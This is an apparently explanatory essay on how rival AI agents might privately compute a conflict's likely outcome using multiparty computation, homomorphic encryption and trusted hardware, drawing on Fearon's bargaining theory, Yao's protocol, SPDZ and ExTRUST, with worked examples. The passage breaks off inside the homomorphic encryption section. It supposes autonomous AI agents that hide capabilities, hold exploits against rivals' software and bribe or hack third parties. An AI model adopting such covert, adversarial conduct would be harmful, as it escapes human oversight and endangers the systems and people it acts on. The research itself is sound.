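# Computing the likely outcome of a conflict in private: secure multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware between rival AI agents

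## Why rivals would want to compute the outcome of a conflict in private

Secure computation uses cryptography or trusted hardware to calculate a result from data that its owners refuse to show one another. Two firms can use it to count the customers they have in common without either handing over its list. A more speculative use is between rival AI agents. Suppose two agents want incompatible things and each could seriously damage the other. They might avoid a fight if they could agree on who would win it, but the forecast depends on the facts each most wants to hide, such as how many machines it controls and which of the other's systems it can already break into. Under the proposal, they would run a conflict simulation, an agreed program that takes each side's private facts and predicts how a fight between them would end, in a way that reveals only the result. That result may be a winner,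 a probability, a share of the stakes or the outcome of a weighted lottery.

Several technologies might let rivals compute the likely outcome of a conflict in private. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets parties compute a function of their secret inputs while learning nothing beyond the agreed output. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows arbitrary computation on data while it stays encrypted. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner and operator. Engineers can argue about whether any of these would work between serious enemies, but the best explanation of why enemies would want them comes from the study of war.

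### The puzzle of a costly fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the observation that both sides lose something in a war and know this beforehand. Whatever division of territory a war ends in, both governments would have done better to agree to it at the start and keep the money and soldiers they lost by fighting. Anyone explaining why rational leaders fight therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing, and Fearon found that most of the usual explanations skip this step. For example, a war isn't explained by each government expecting to gain more from it than it would lose, because there can still be a bargain that both would prefer.

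Fearon proved that such a bargain exists under three fairly mild assumptions. There is one true probability that a given side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side is risk-seeking. The thing in dispute is divisible, or the parties can make up the difference with payments. Let the stakes be worth 1, let p be the chance that A wins, and let cA and cB be what fighting costs each side. By fighting, A expects p − cA and B expects 1 − p − cB. If both sides are risk-neutral, any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both of them. The width of this bargaining range is the total cost of the fight, cA + cB.

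Suppose two AI agents, A and B, dispute a stock of computing hardware. A has strength 60, and we assume B knows this to keep the arithmetic short. B has strength 40 (weak) or 90 (strong), and only B knows which. If they fight, A wins with probability a/(a+b), where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Each side also loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes by fighting, whoever wins.

| | B is weak (40) | B is strong (90) |
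|---|---|---|
| Chance that A wins | 60/100 = 0.6 | 60/150 = 0.4 |
| What A expects from fighting | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| What B expects from fighting | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shares for A that avoid a fight | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Now suppose A makes a single demand, which B can either accept or reject by going to war. A weak B accepts any demand up to 0.7, because war would leave it with 0.3. A strong B accepts any demand up to 0.5. If A knew B's strength, it would demand the most B would accept, and there would be no war in either case.

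But A does not know whether B is weak or strong. Suppose A believes B is weak with probability 0.6. Then only two demands are worth considering. If A asks for 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A gets 0.5 for certain. If A asks for 0.7, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A expects 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A therefore asks for 0.7, and war follows with probability 0.4.

War can start here without either side making a mistake. A knows that its demand may lead to war, but takes the risk because the larger demand leaves it better off on average whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. If war comes, it destroys 0.2 of the stakes and leaves A with an expected 0.3, when B would have conceded 0.5. In Fearon's own model, A is uncertain about B's costs of fighting rather than its strength, but A faces the same trade-off, because a larger demand gets it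 more if B accepts but makes war more likely. He showed that under broad conditions A's best demand carries some chance of war unless A's own costs are too large. In the example, A would make the safe demand if fighting cost it more than 0.2.

B cannot solve this problem by saying how strong it is. Both kinds of B would like A to ask for 0.5, so both would claim to be strong, and A would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon also proved a version of this result. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. A learns more from an announcement if B loses something by making it. For example, a government can mobilise troops or sign an alliance, which a weaker or less determined government might hesitate to do. But some of the most convincing signals are convincing because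 they raise the risk of war.

A second reason for silence, and the more important one for what follows, is that revealing an advantage can weaken it. Fearon illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to well over 1, which is how two sides can fail to see a bargaining range. Much of the gap arose because the Japanese knew, and the Russians did not, how good the reformed Japanese army was and how thoroughly Japanese intelligence had mapped Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan was willing to compromise and made repeated offers. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese claim that its army was excellent, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

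The logic is more certain than how often this happens among real governments. Fearon pointed out that if hidden strength were often a major cause of war, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding that a stubborn opponent must be stronger than they had thought, and he did not know of one clear instance. Examples of leaders revising their view of an opponent's willingness to fight are easy to find. He allowed that disagreements about relative power may come more often from analysts who reason differently about the same facts. To the extent that he is right, rivals lack a shared model of war at least as much as they lack a private channel.

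Fearon found two explanations of war between rational states convincing. The first is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which two states can agree about everything and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep the bargain, for example when one is growing stronger and will want better terms later. By itself, a conflict simulation addresses only the private information, so any proposal to use one also needs a separate way to enforce the bargain.

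### Replacing the fight with a simulation

Fearon observed that if both sides pooled what they know, they would arrive at a common military estimate, which would reveal bargains that both prefer to fighting. Users of the online forum LessWrong applied this idea to AIs, suggesting that two AIs about to go to war could agree on a procedure for predicting the outcome, such as a simulated war, and commit in advance to accepting the result. One sceptical reply was that an information gap wide enough to make two agents fight might also make them refuse the procedure.

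In another version, both sides declare all their capabilities to a trusted third party, who simulates the conflict to work out each side's chances of winning. The result can itself reveal a secret. If A thinks it is far stronger and then hears that B has an even chance of winning, A will suspect a hidden weapon and can search its own defences for the weakness. The suggested fix is for both sides to sign a treaty covering every possible result before the simulation runs. By the time A learns that B has a hidden advantage, A already owes B whatever the treaty specifies for that result.

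The idea also appears in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. In its example, two countries dispute a territory worth d to each, and fighting would cost each of them c. If the first country would win with probability p, fighting gives them pd − c and (1 − p)d − c on average. If both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins a fraction p of the runs, they can instead draw one run at random and give the whole territory to its winner. Their average payoffs are then pd and (1 − p)d, so each saves c.

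Clifton took the case from the political scientist Robert Powell, who used it in 2006 to show that indivisible stakes need not cause war, because rivals can settle who gets a throne or a holy city by weighted lottery. Fearon had made much the same point, citing a report that Mafia families allocated construction contracts by lot. In the running example, such a lottery gives A an average of 0.6 against weak B and 0.4 against strong B. In either case, A and B each get 0.1 more than they would from fighting.

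That comparison assumes that a fight is certain, but A can instead demand 0.7 and see whether B accepts. A expects 0.54 from this gamble. On A's beliefs the draw is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so A would turn down a treaty that divided the stakes strictly by the odds of victory. It would sign one that gave it the odds plus 0.05, since it would then expect 0.57. Both kinds of B would still do better under that treaty than by fighting (0.35 instead of 0.3 for weak B, 0.55 instead of 0.5 for strong B). So terms exist that everyone prefers, but the parties still have to bargain over them, even with a simulator.

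A larger gap in Clifton's example is that the two countries already agree on p. If p depends on secrets, somebody has to put them into the simulator, and the example doesn't explain how. Clifton did not claim to solve this problem. He concluded that simulated conflict rules out indivisible stakes as an explanation, which leaves incomplete information and the difficulty of credible commitment as the plausible ones.

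Greater intelligence does not obviously close the gap either. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that highly capable AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work, or more so) might still end up in costly conflict, which it defines as a case where there is another outcome that all the agents involved would have preferred. It also raises the possibility that a conflict which is terrible for people might do the AGIs very little harm by their own standards. In that case the bargaining range is narrow and the agents have little reason to build a simulator.

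### Why B does not simply open its books

Someone might still object that private computation is unnecessary because B could let A's inspectors in. A could then see for itself whether B's strength is 40 or 90, rather than rely on B's word.

Economists have a well-known argument, called unraveling, that this should work. Suppose B can prove its strength without any loss to itself. If B is strong, it does so, A asks for 0.5, and there is no war. A therefore takes a refusal to be inspected as a sign of weakness and asks for 0.7, which a weak B accepts. A learns whether B is strong even when B reveals nothing, because a strong B would have offered proof.

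The argument fails if the inspectors learn more than they were sent to find out. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 proposes a split of some territory, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 2's army is weak or strong, as before. It also has a weak point in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. A correct guess helps country 1 and hurts country 2, but a wrong guess hurts country 1 more than a correct one helps it, so at even odds it doesn't attack. But inspectors assessing the army will also find out where the weak point is.

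Once they have, country 1 no longer has to guess, and it attacks. A strong country 2 can foresee this, so it keeps its gates shut. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that if country 1 initially thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough, the strong country 2 can end up at war even though it could have proved its strength.

In the running example, strong B expects 0.5 from fighting. If it lets A inspect it, A asks for 0.5 and leaves B the other 0.5, so B is only just willing to be inspected. If the inspection also shows A a weak point, and that leaves B even 0.01 worse off, B prefers war. A could offer B more, but the extra would have to cover the value of the exposed weak point, which A can judge only after seeing it.

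An AI agent may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. A participant in the LessWrong discussions gave the example of an agent whose power rests on an unpublished flaw in its rival's software. The agent cannot demonstrate the weapon without showing the rival what to repair. Japan faced a milder form of this problem in 1904, since its army would still have been a good one after a Russian inspection.

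Arms control offers some evidence that this problem occurs in practice. Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do, which is puzzling for the same reason that war is. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to monitoring. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other complies, but not so much that it threatens the security of the side being inspected. For many pairs of rivals, no level of transparency meets both conditions. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a notice for a seminar by Vaynman, adds that information used to check an agreement can also reveal targets or other capabilities.

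Rivals do sometimes accept intrusive visits from ordinary inspectors, despite the trade-off between transparency and security. Jane Vaynman's more recent *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to its New Books Network page, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can open the way to agreements between adversaries, and that these agreements differ greatly in how much verification they demand. The trade-off is therefore a bigger obstacle in some circumstances than in others.

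If B is strong, it would like an inspector who reports that fact and forgets everything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy was conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only if the other side is committed to an agreed use of it. Cryptography aims for something closer to such an inspector.

### What an honest go-between would do

Cryptographers have a standard way of writing down a wish of this kind. They describe an imaginary, perfectly honest third party, which they call the ideal functionality, and they ask of a real protocol that it imitate this party's behaviour. For a conflict simulation the ideal functionality is easy to state:

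1. A and B each hand their private facts to the third party, out of the other's sight. In the example these are A's 60 and B's 40 or 90. A realistic program would want a great deal more.
2. The third party runs the program that both sides agreed on beforehand.
3. It gives the verdict to both sides, and nothing else ever leaves its hands.

A real protocol replaces this third party with messages between A's computers and B's, or with a chip that both have reason to trust. It counts as secure if a cheat can achieve nothing against it that they could not also achieve against the imaginary protocol that has the third party. This definition combines several guarantees, which are worth separating because a given technology may provide only some of them.

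Privacy means that each side learns only the verdict and whatever it can infer from the verdict and its own input. A computation can meet this definition and still let one side infer some of the other's secrets. This is called output leakage, and even the imaginary third party cannot prevent it.

Correctness means that the result is what the agreed program produces from the inputs the two sides entered, so A cannot change a 0.4 to a 0.6. It does not guarantee that the inputs are true. If B is weak but enters a strength of 90, which is called input substitution, the program will correctly compute a result from that false number.

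Independence of inputs means that neither side can base its input on the other's. Privacy does not guarantee this. With some kinds of encryption, B could copy the encrypted message containing A's strength and, without reading it, change the copy so that it contains a slightly larger number. B would then enter a strength just above A's without knowing either figure.

Fairness means that either both sides get the result or neither does. It matters much more between A and B than between friends, because a side that learns first that it would lose has a strong reason to disconnect before the other side gets the result, and prepare.

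These guarantees depend on the kind of adversary a protocol is designed to withstand. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn the other side's secrets from everything it sees. A malicious adversary may deviate in any way, such as by sending malformed messages, stopping halfway or running different software from what it promised. Protocols that only have to withstand semi-honest adversaries generally need fewer computing resources. Two agents considering war on each other would be foolish to rely on such a protocol unless something outside it forces both of them to follow it.

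Many protocols also assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the computing parties do not collude or cheat. When A and B are the only parties, this assumption fails if either is dishonest. To restore it, they would have to share the computation with outside parties, and each would have to believe that the other had not bribed, threatened or hacked those parties.

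## The case for secure multiparty computation

Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to do without the honest third party. If a program could compute the verdict from both sides' secrets, A and B can compute it by exchanging messages between their own computers, without trusting a mediator or a chip. The protocols are as secure as the third party would be, with one exception: when there are only two parties, either can stop before the end. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard.

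### Two millionaires

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao describes two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. If we replace wealth with strength, this is already a crude conflict simulation that outputs which side is stronger. Yao's solution handles whole numbers from 1 to 10, so we scale A's strength of 60 to 6 and B's strength of 40 or 90 to 4 or 9. A publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a number, but only A can decrypt the result.

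1. B picks a large random number x and encrypts it with A's key. Call the result k.
2. B sends A a number slightly below k. A weak B sends k − 3 and a strong B sends k − 8.
3. A decrypts this number and the nine that follow it. One of the ten results is x, in fourth place if B is weak and in ninth place if B is strong. All ten look equally random to A.
4. A picks a random prime number, divides each result by it and keeps only the remainders.
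5. A leaves the first six remainders as they are, because its strength is 6, and adds 1 to the other four. It sends all ten to B, along with the prime.
6. B looks at the place where x should be. A weak B finds the fourth remainder unchanged, so A is at least as strong. A strong B finds that the ninth is too large by 1, so B is stronger.
7. B tells A the answer.

A cannot work out B's strength from the number it receives in step 2, because it doesn't know k. B cannot tell which of the other nine remainders A changed, because it never saw the originals. The division in step 4 stops B from encrypting the numbers it gets back and checking whether they match the ones A decrypted.

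In this version, B can lie in step 7, and the amount of data grows with the range of possible strengths, so a scale of one to a million would need a million remainders. Yao also stated more general theorems that address both weaknesses. Any function that a circuit of logic gates can compute has a private protocol, and the amount of data exchanged grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Another version makes the chance of undetected cheating as small as the parties like, without requiring either to reveal its input. However, Yao noted that no protocol can stop a party from behaving as if it held a different number, a problem called input substitution.

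One of the uses he listed was "oblivious negotiation". Alice wants to sell Bob a house, and each has a bargaining strategy. They enter their strategies into a joint computation and learn only the price, or that there is no deal. A and B could use this too, since they would still have to bargain over the terms with a conflict simulation. They could enter their bargaining strategies together with their military secrets and learn only the settlement.

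### From one comparison to any verdict

Five years later, in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson pointed out a gap in game theory, which is that a game in which players hide information from one another generally needs a trusted extra person to run it. They wanted to remove this person from every game, and they counted the struggles of companies, governments and armies as games.

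They proved that if trapdoor functions exist, any number of parties can compute the output of any agreed program without revealing their secrets. Anyone can compute a trapdoor function, but it is hard to reverse without a secret key. The parties' secrets are safe against any number of semi-honest parties, or against malicious parties that make up less than half the group. The program may make random choices, so the theorem covers a weighted lottery as well as a forecast.

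Goldreich and colleagues handled malicious parties by taking a protocol for semi-honest ones and forcing everyone to follow it. Each party first commits to its input and random choices. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every message, showing that it followed the protocol without revealing its input or random choices. If a party quits, the others reconstruct its input and finish without it.

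That last step needs an honest majority, which A and B cannot count on by themselves. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, a short note on the result by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, explains that without an honest majority, a dishonest party can halt the run and deprive the honest party of the verdict, although the honest party will know who did it. The dishonest party still learns nothing about the honest party's input beyond what the verdict reveals.

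Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, showed that secure multiparty computation doesn't have to rely on hard mathematical problems. If every pair of parties has a private channel, even an opponent with unlimited computing power learns nothing extra, provided that fewer than half the parties are semi-honest adversaries or fewer than a third are malicious. Beaver, in *Secure Multiparty Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems Tolerating a Faulty Minority*, raised the limit for malicious parties to just under half.

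Two rivals on their own cannot have this kind of security. Suppose A and B each hold a bit and want to know only whether either bit is 1. Ben-Or and colleagues observed that any protocol for answering even this question leaks information unless it relies on cryptographic assumptions. So A and B must either rely on a problem that neither can solve or bring in other parties.

### Splitting a secret in two

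Many modern protocols rely on secret sharing, in which the parties split each secret into random-looking pieces and compute on the pieces. The running example is small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so A and B divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder.

A splits its strength of 60 by picking 17 at random, which it keeps, and sending B the remaining 43. If B is weak, it splits its strength of 40 into 75, which it sends to A, and 66, which it keeps. These add up to 141, which leaves 40 after subtracting 101. B learns nothing about A's strength from the 43, because every strength from 0 to 100 was equally likely to produce it.

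To add the two strengths, each side adds the shares it holds. A gets 17 + 75 = 92. B gets 43 + 66 = 109, which becomes 8. These are shares of the total, since 92 + 8 = 100, and neither side had to send a message to compute them. In a real simulation the two sides would keep this total secret, because A could subtract its own 60 from it and learn that B is weak.

Multiplication is harder. The product of (17 + 43) and (75 + 66) includes terms such as 17 × 66, in which one number belongs to A and the other to B. Protocols often handle this with a Beaver triple, named after Donald Beaver. This consists of two random numbers and their product, which the parties prepare in advance and split between them, so that neither knows any of the three. Let the triple be 5, 7 and 35. A and B use it to mask the strengths, and together they reveal only the differences 60 − 5 = 55 and 40 − 7 = 33. The product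 of the strengths is then

60 × 40 = (5 + 55) × (7 + 33) = 35 + 55×7 + 33×5 + 55×33 = 2400.

Both sides know 55 and 33, and they hold shares of 5, 7 and 35, so each can work out its share of the answer alone. Suppose A's shares of the triple are 90, 30 and 12, and B's are 16, 78 and 23. A computes 12 + 55×30 + 33×90 + 55×33, which is 84 modulo 101. B computes 23 + 55×78 + 33×16, which is 94 modulo 101. Only one side adds 55×33, since otherwise they would count it twice. The two shares add up to 178, which is 77 modulo 101, the same remainder as 2400. Real protocols use a modulus large enough that such numbers don't wrap around.

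The revealed 55 is useless to B unless it knows the random number that masks A's strength. If that number is 5, A's strength is 60, but if it is 6, A's strength is 61. Each possible strength corresponds to exactly one such number, and all of them are equally likely, so B learns nothing. This works only if the triple is random, secret and never reused. If the same 5 masked two of A's secrets, B could subtract one revealed number from the other and learn how far apart the secrets are. If B broke into A's computer and copied A's half of the triples, it could combine them with its own half and unmask everything, so A has to guard even its unused triples as closely as its secrets.

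Programs that can add and multiply hidden numbers can compute anything, because they can imitate a computer's logic gates. Some operations, such as the division in a/(a+b), are awkward, but the weighted lottery doesn't need division. A and B each contribute a secret random digit, and the protocol adds them and keeps only the last digit of the sum as r. If either side picks its digit at random, the other cannot rig the draw. A wins if r × (a + b) is less than 10 × a. Against a weak B, 100r must be less than 600, which is true for six of the ten digits. Against a strong B, 150r must be less than 600, which is true for four. These are the odds of 0.6 and 0.4 from the original example, and A and B reveal only who won.

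### Garbled circuits

With secret sharing, A and B exchange messages for each multiplication. They can do independent multiplications at the same time, but a multiplication that needs the result of another has to wait for it. Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds to cross the network and the simulation has 10,000 steps that each depend on the last. A and B will spend more than eight minutes waiting for messages.

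Garbled circuits avoid most of these delays. The idea is Yao's, although, as Snyder remarks in a tutorial on the method, he never published it. One party prepares an encrypted version of the whole program and the other runs it, without seeing what any of the intermediate values mean. Here A prepares it and B runs it:

1. A and B write the program as a circuit of logic gates connected by wires, each of which carries a 0 or a 1. To compare two strengths below 128, seven AND gates are enough, along with some XOR gates, which cost almost nothing.
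2. For every wire, A picks two random keys. One stands for 0 and the other for 1.
3. For every AND gate, A makes a table with four entries, one for each combination of inputs. The entry for two 1s contains the output wire's key for 1, and the other three contain its key for 0. A encrypts each entry with the two input keys it belongs to and shuffles the table.
4. A sends B the tables, together with the keys for the bits of A's own strength. B cannot tell whether a random key stands for 0 or 1.
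5. B obtains the keys for the bits of its own strength, in a way that hides from A which keys it takes.
6. At each gate, B has one key for each input, so it can decrypt just one entry. This gives it a key for the next gate. When B reaches the end, A's instructions tell it whether the final key means 0 or 1.

Step 5 uses oblivious transfer, in which A offers two messages, B reads one, and A doesn't find out which. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, A first publishes a trapdoor function that only A can reverse. B picks two random numbers, one for each message, applies the function to the number for the message it wants, and sends A the transformed number and the unchanged one in the order of the messages. A reverses the function on both and uses the results to mask its two messages. B knows only one of the results, so it can remove only one mask. A can't tell which message B read,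 because the two numbers it received look equally random. A malicious B could apply the function to both numbers and read both messages, so rivals would need a version that prevents this.

Garbled circuits suit a verdict that depends mainly on comparisons and yes-or-no decisions. They are especially suitable if A and B are far apart, because the number of exchanges doesn't grow with the number of steps in the program. Secret sharing is usually better for long calculations with large numbers, because a circuit needs thousands of AND gates to multiply two 64-bit numbers, and A must send a table for each gate.

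Snyder notes that the basic protocol is secure only if both parties follow it. A could prepare a circuit for a different program, such as one whose output reveals whether B is strong, and B could not tell because it would see only scrambled tables. One remedy is for A to prepare many copies of the circuit. B picks some at random, makes A reveal all the keys for them, checks that those copies contain the agreed program, and runs the rest. B would probably catch A if many of the copies were false, but every extra copy adds work for both sides.

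### Catching a false share

Secret sharing has the same kind of weakness. When A and B put their shares together to reveal a number, B can announce the wrong share. If B announces 53 instead of 43, A's strength appears to be 70 rather than 60, and everything they compute from that number will be wrong.

*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) described a protocol that catches such lies even if all but one of the parties are malicious. It became known as SPDZ, after its authors' initials, and led to a family of related protocols. These protocols attach a message authentication code to each hidden number, which is a tag that depends on a secret key. Someone who changes the number without knowing the key cannot produce a matching tag.

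Suppose the key is 22, which A and B hold as shares of 9 and 13, so that neither knows it. The tag for a number is the number multiplied by the key, so A's 60 has the tag 22 × 60 = 1320, or 7 modulo 101. A and B also hold shares of the tag, say 50 and 58. To check a revealed number, each side multiplies the number by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. If the revealed number is the correct 60, A gets 50 − 9 × 60, which is 15 modulo 101, and B gets 58 − 13 × 60, which is 86. These add up to 101, or 0 modulo 101, so the number passes.

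If B's lie turns the 60 into 70, A's result is 26 and B's is 57. These add up to 83, so A stops the computation. To pass the check, B would have to raise its result by 18. B knows that it changed the number by 10, but it would need the key to work out the 18 from that. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101 with a modulus of 101, and negligible with the much larger modulus of a real protocol. Both sides have to commit to their results before either reveals one, because otherwise B could wait for A's 26 and then announce 75.

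The tags roughly double the data each side stores and the arithmetic it does on that data. Preparing Beaver triples adds even more work, because all three numbers in a triple now need tags too. The original SPDZ protocol makes the triples with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited amount of arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Damgård and colleagues reported in 2011 that preparing one 64-bit multiplication for three parties took about 13 milliseconds, which they said was a hundred to a thousand times faster than earlier methods. At that rate, preparing a million multiplications would take about three and a half hours, though later protocols are faster.

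The preparation depends on neither the secrets nor the program, so A and B could build up a stock of triples while relations were good. In a crisis they would only have to run the second phase, which is much quicker. But they would have to protect the stock for as long as they kept it.

### Letting outsiders hold the shares

A and B could instead split their secrets into pieces and distribute the pieces among several outside parties that run the computation for them. No single outsider sees the secrets, so this is easier than finding one mediator that both rivals trust.

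A could hide its strength of 60 from three outsiders by making it the starting height of a line. The line rises at each step by an amount A picks at random, here 12. The outsiders receive one share each, which are the line's heights after one, two and three steps (72, 84 and 96). Any two outsiders could together work out where the line starts, but one height alone fits every possible start. If B's strength is 40 and its line rises by 30, its shares are 70, 100 and 29 (130 modulo 101). Each outsider adds its two shares, again modulo 101, and the results are 41, 83 and 24. These lie on a line that starts at 100, the sum of the two strengths.

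They can also multiply their shares, which gives 91, 17 and 57. These lie on a parabola that starts at 77, the same remainder of 2400 as before. The three outsiders have the three points needed to fix a parabola. Ben-Or and colleagues add a step that turns the parabola back into a fresh random line so the computation can continue. Two parties would have too few points, which is one way to see why A and B need either cryptographic assumptions or help from other parties.

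If a majority of the outsiders are honest, they can finish the computation even if one of them drops out, and they can deliver the result to both rivals at once. They also avoid much of the computationally heavy cryptography that A and B would need on their own. Organisations already use secure computation for loosely similar purposes. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies, which would not hand over their raw data. But those companies had far less reason to sabotage one another than A and B do.

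If two of the three outsiders collude, they can reconstruct both rivals' secrets without disturbing the computation or leaving a trace. If they keep their shares, they can do this years later. If they are willing to break the rules, they may also be able to change the verdict. A therefore has a strong reason to bribe or hack two outsiders. If A and B each choose one outsider and agree on the third, and A controls the one it chose, A needs to corrupt only the third to learn B's secrets. Adding outsiders would help, because A would have to corrupt more of them, unless they all run the same software and A knows of a flaw in it.

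A and B can instead take part in the computation themselves, using a protocol such as SPDZ that stays secure even if all parties but one are malicious. Nobody can then reconstruct B's secret without B's share of it, even if A has corrupted every other party, so B has to trust only its own computers and the cryptography. However, either rival can again stop the computation.

### Comparing secret stockpiles of exploits

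Governments stockpile exploits, which are ways of breaking into software through flaws that its makers have not fixed. No state would publish its list, but *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) sets out in some detail how hostile states could use secure multiparty computation to find exploits that more than one of them holds. Such an exploit is worth less as a weapon, because the other side may already have a defence against it, so its owners might agree to report the flaw and have it fixed.

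They first built a simpler prototype, in which states publish a fingerprint of each exploit, computed with a hash function. Identical exploits have identical fingerprints, and nobody can run the function backwards. But a rival can compute the fingerprints of many plausible exploits on its own computers and look for matches without anyone else noticing. If B published a fingerprint of its strength, A could use the same attack, computing the fingerprints of 40 and 90 to see which one matched.

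The main design uses MPC instead. Each state describes its exploits in a standard form (the product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function) and enters a fingerprint of each description into a joint computation. States with short lists add random dummy entries so that nobody learns how many exploits they have. With each entry, a state supplies two random codes, one meaning "only you have this" and one meaning "someone else has it too". The circuit merges the lists in sorted order, so that identical entries are adjacent, and selects the right code for each entry. It then shuffles the selected codes and reveals them to everyone, but only the state that supplied a code knows what it means. If more than two states take part, a state that learns its exploit is shared doesn't learn who else has it.

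Reinhold and colleagues assumed that all but one of the states might be malicious and working together. They therefore chose a version of garbled circuits in which all the parties prepare the tables jointly, so that no state knows all the keys. To prepare the tables, they used the MASCOT protocol, which uses authentication codes like those in SPDZ to guard against cheating. They ruled out trusted execution environments because each state would have to trust the countries that make the chips not to build in a back door. For larger groups, they suggested handing the computation to a few neutral institutions that would not collude, and compared this to the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the nuclear agreement with Iran.

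They estimated the running time with a random circuit that had as many AND gates as the real one. They ran it on five servers over a simulated long-distance network, where a message took about 100 milliseconds to go out and back. These are their results in minutes:

| Most exploits held by any state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (labelled 100) | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
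| 1,000 (labelled 500) | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,500 (labelled 1,000) | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The labels in brackets come from the paper's table, while the other sizes come from its text. The text is probably right. For five states, the paper's formula for circuit size implies running times in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 3.4 for 500, 1,000 and 1,500 exploits, which is close to the ratio in the table. For 100, 500 and 1,000 exploits, the ratio would be about 1 to 6 to 14. There were only five servers, so the figures for ten and fifteen states must come from extrapolation or from running several simulated states on one machine.

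Reinhold and colleagues argue that half an hour is acceptable for a check that governments might run daily or weekly. The 31-minute run involved about 48 million AND gates, or roughly 26,000 a second, which gives some idea of the speed mutually hostile parties could achieve on ordinary hardware. But the circuit only sorts lists and looks for identical entries, whereas a conflict simulation would have to work out what the listed exploits could do to a particular opponent.

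ExTRUST was a design with benchmarks, and states had not used it. Reinhold and colleagues left open whether experts in different countries would describe the same flaw in the same way. If they didn't, the system would miss the match. A and B would face a harder version of this problem. Before entering a strength of 60 or 90 into any protocol, they would have to agree on how to measure machines, software and secret weapons on the same scale.

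## The case for homomorphic encryption

With secure multiparty computation, the amount of data that A and B exchange grows with the length of the simulation. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this. A and B encrypt their secrets and send them to a single machine, which runs the whole simulation on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted verdict. They exchange the same small number of messages before and after the simulation, however long it is.

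The machine never receives the secrets unencrypted, so it could belong to A, to B or to a company that rents out computers. Even if A bribes the operator, A gets only encrypted data.

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody found a convincing way to do it until Gentry did in 2009. He explains his method in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* by describing a jeweller who doesn't trust her workers. She locks her gold and diamonds in a transparent box with built-in gloves. A worker can make a ring inside the box but can't take anything out, and only the jeweller has the key.

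### Hiding a number behind noise

Most current schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors. If you know that 4,321 times a secret number is 6,677, you can work out the secret. With hundreds of secret numbers you need hundreds of equations, but a computer can still solve them quickly. If every equation is off by a small random amount, nobody knows an efficient way to solve them. However, the cryptographer Matthew Green cautions in a 2026 post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, that too few people have studied such problems to be certain that there isn't one.

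In a toy version, the key is the single number 837, and we keep only the last four digits of every result. A encrypts its strength of 60 as follows:

1. A multiplies 60 by 10 to leave room for an error, which gives 600.
2. It picks a random number, 4,321, and multiplies it by the key. The last four digits are 6,677.
3. It adds the 600 and a small random error of 3, which gives 7,280. The encrypted strength is the pair (4,321; 7,280).

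Anyone with the key can multiply it by 4,321 again to get 6,677, then subtract that from 7,280. This leaves 603, which rounds to 600, so the strength is 60. A real key contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, because a rival could find a one-number key by trying every possibility.

Suppose B is weak and encrypts its strength of 40 with the random number 2,758 and an error of −1, which gives (2,758; 8,845). The machine can add the strengths by adding the pairs, which gives (7,079; 6,125). This decrypts to 1,002, or 100 after rounding. The extra 2 is the sum of the two errors. After many additions the total error could exceed 5, and the result would round to the wrong number.

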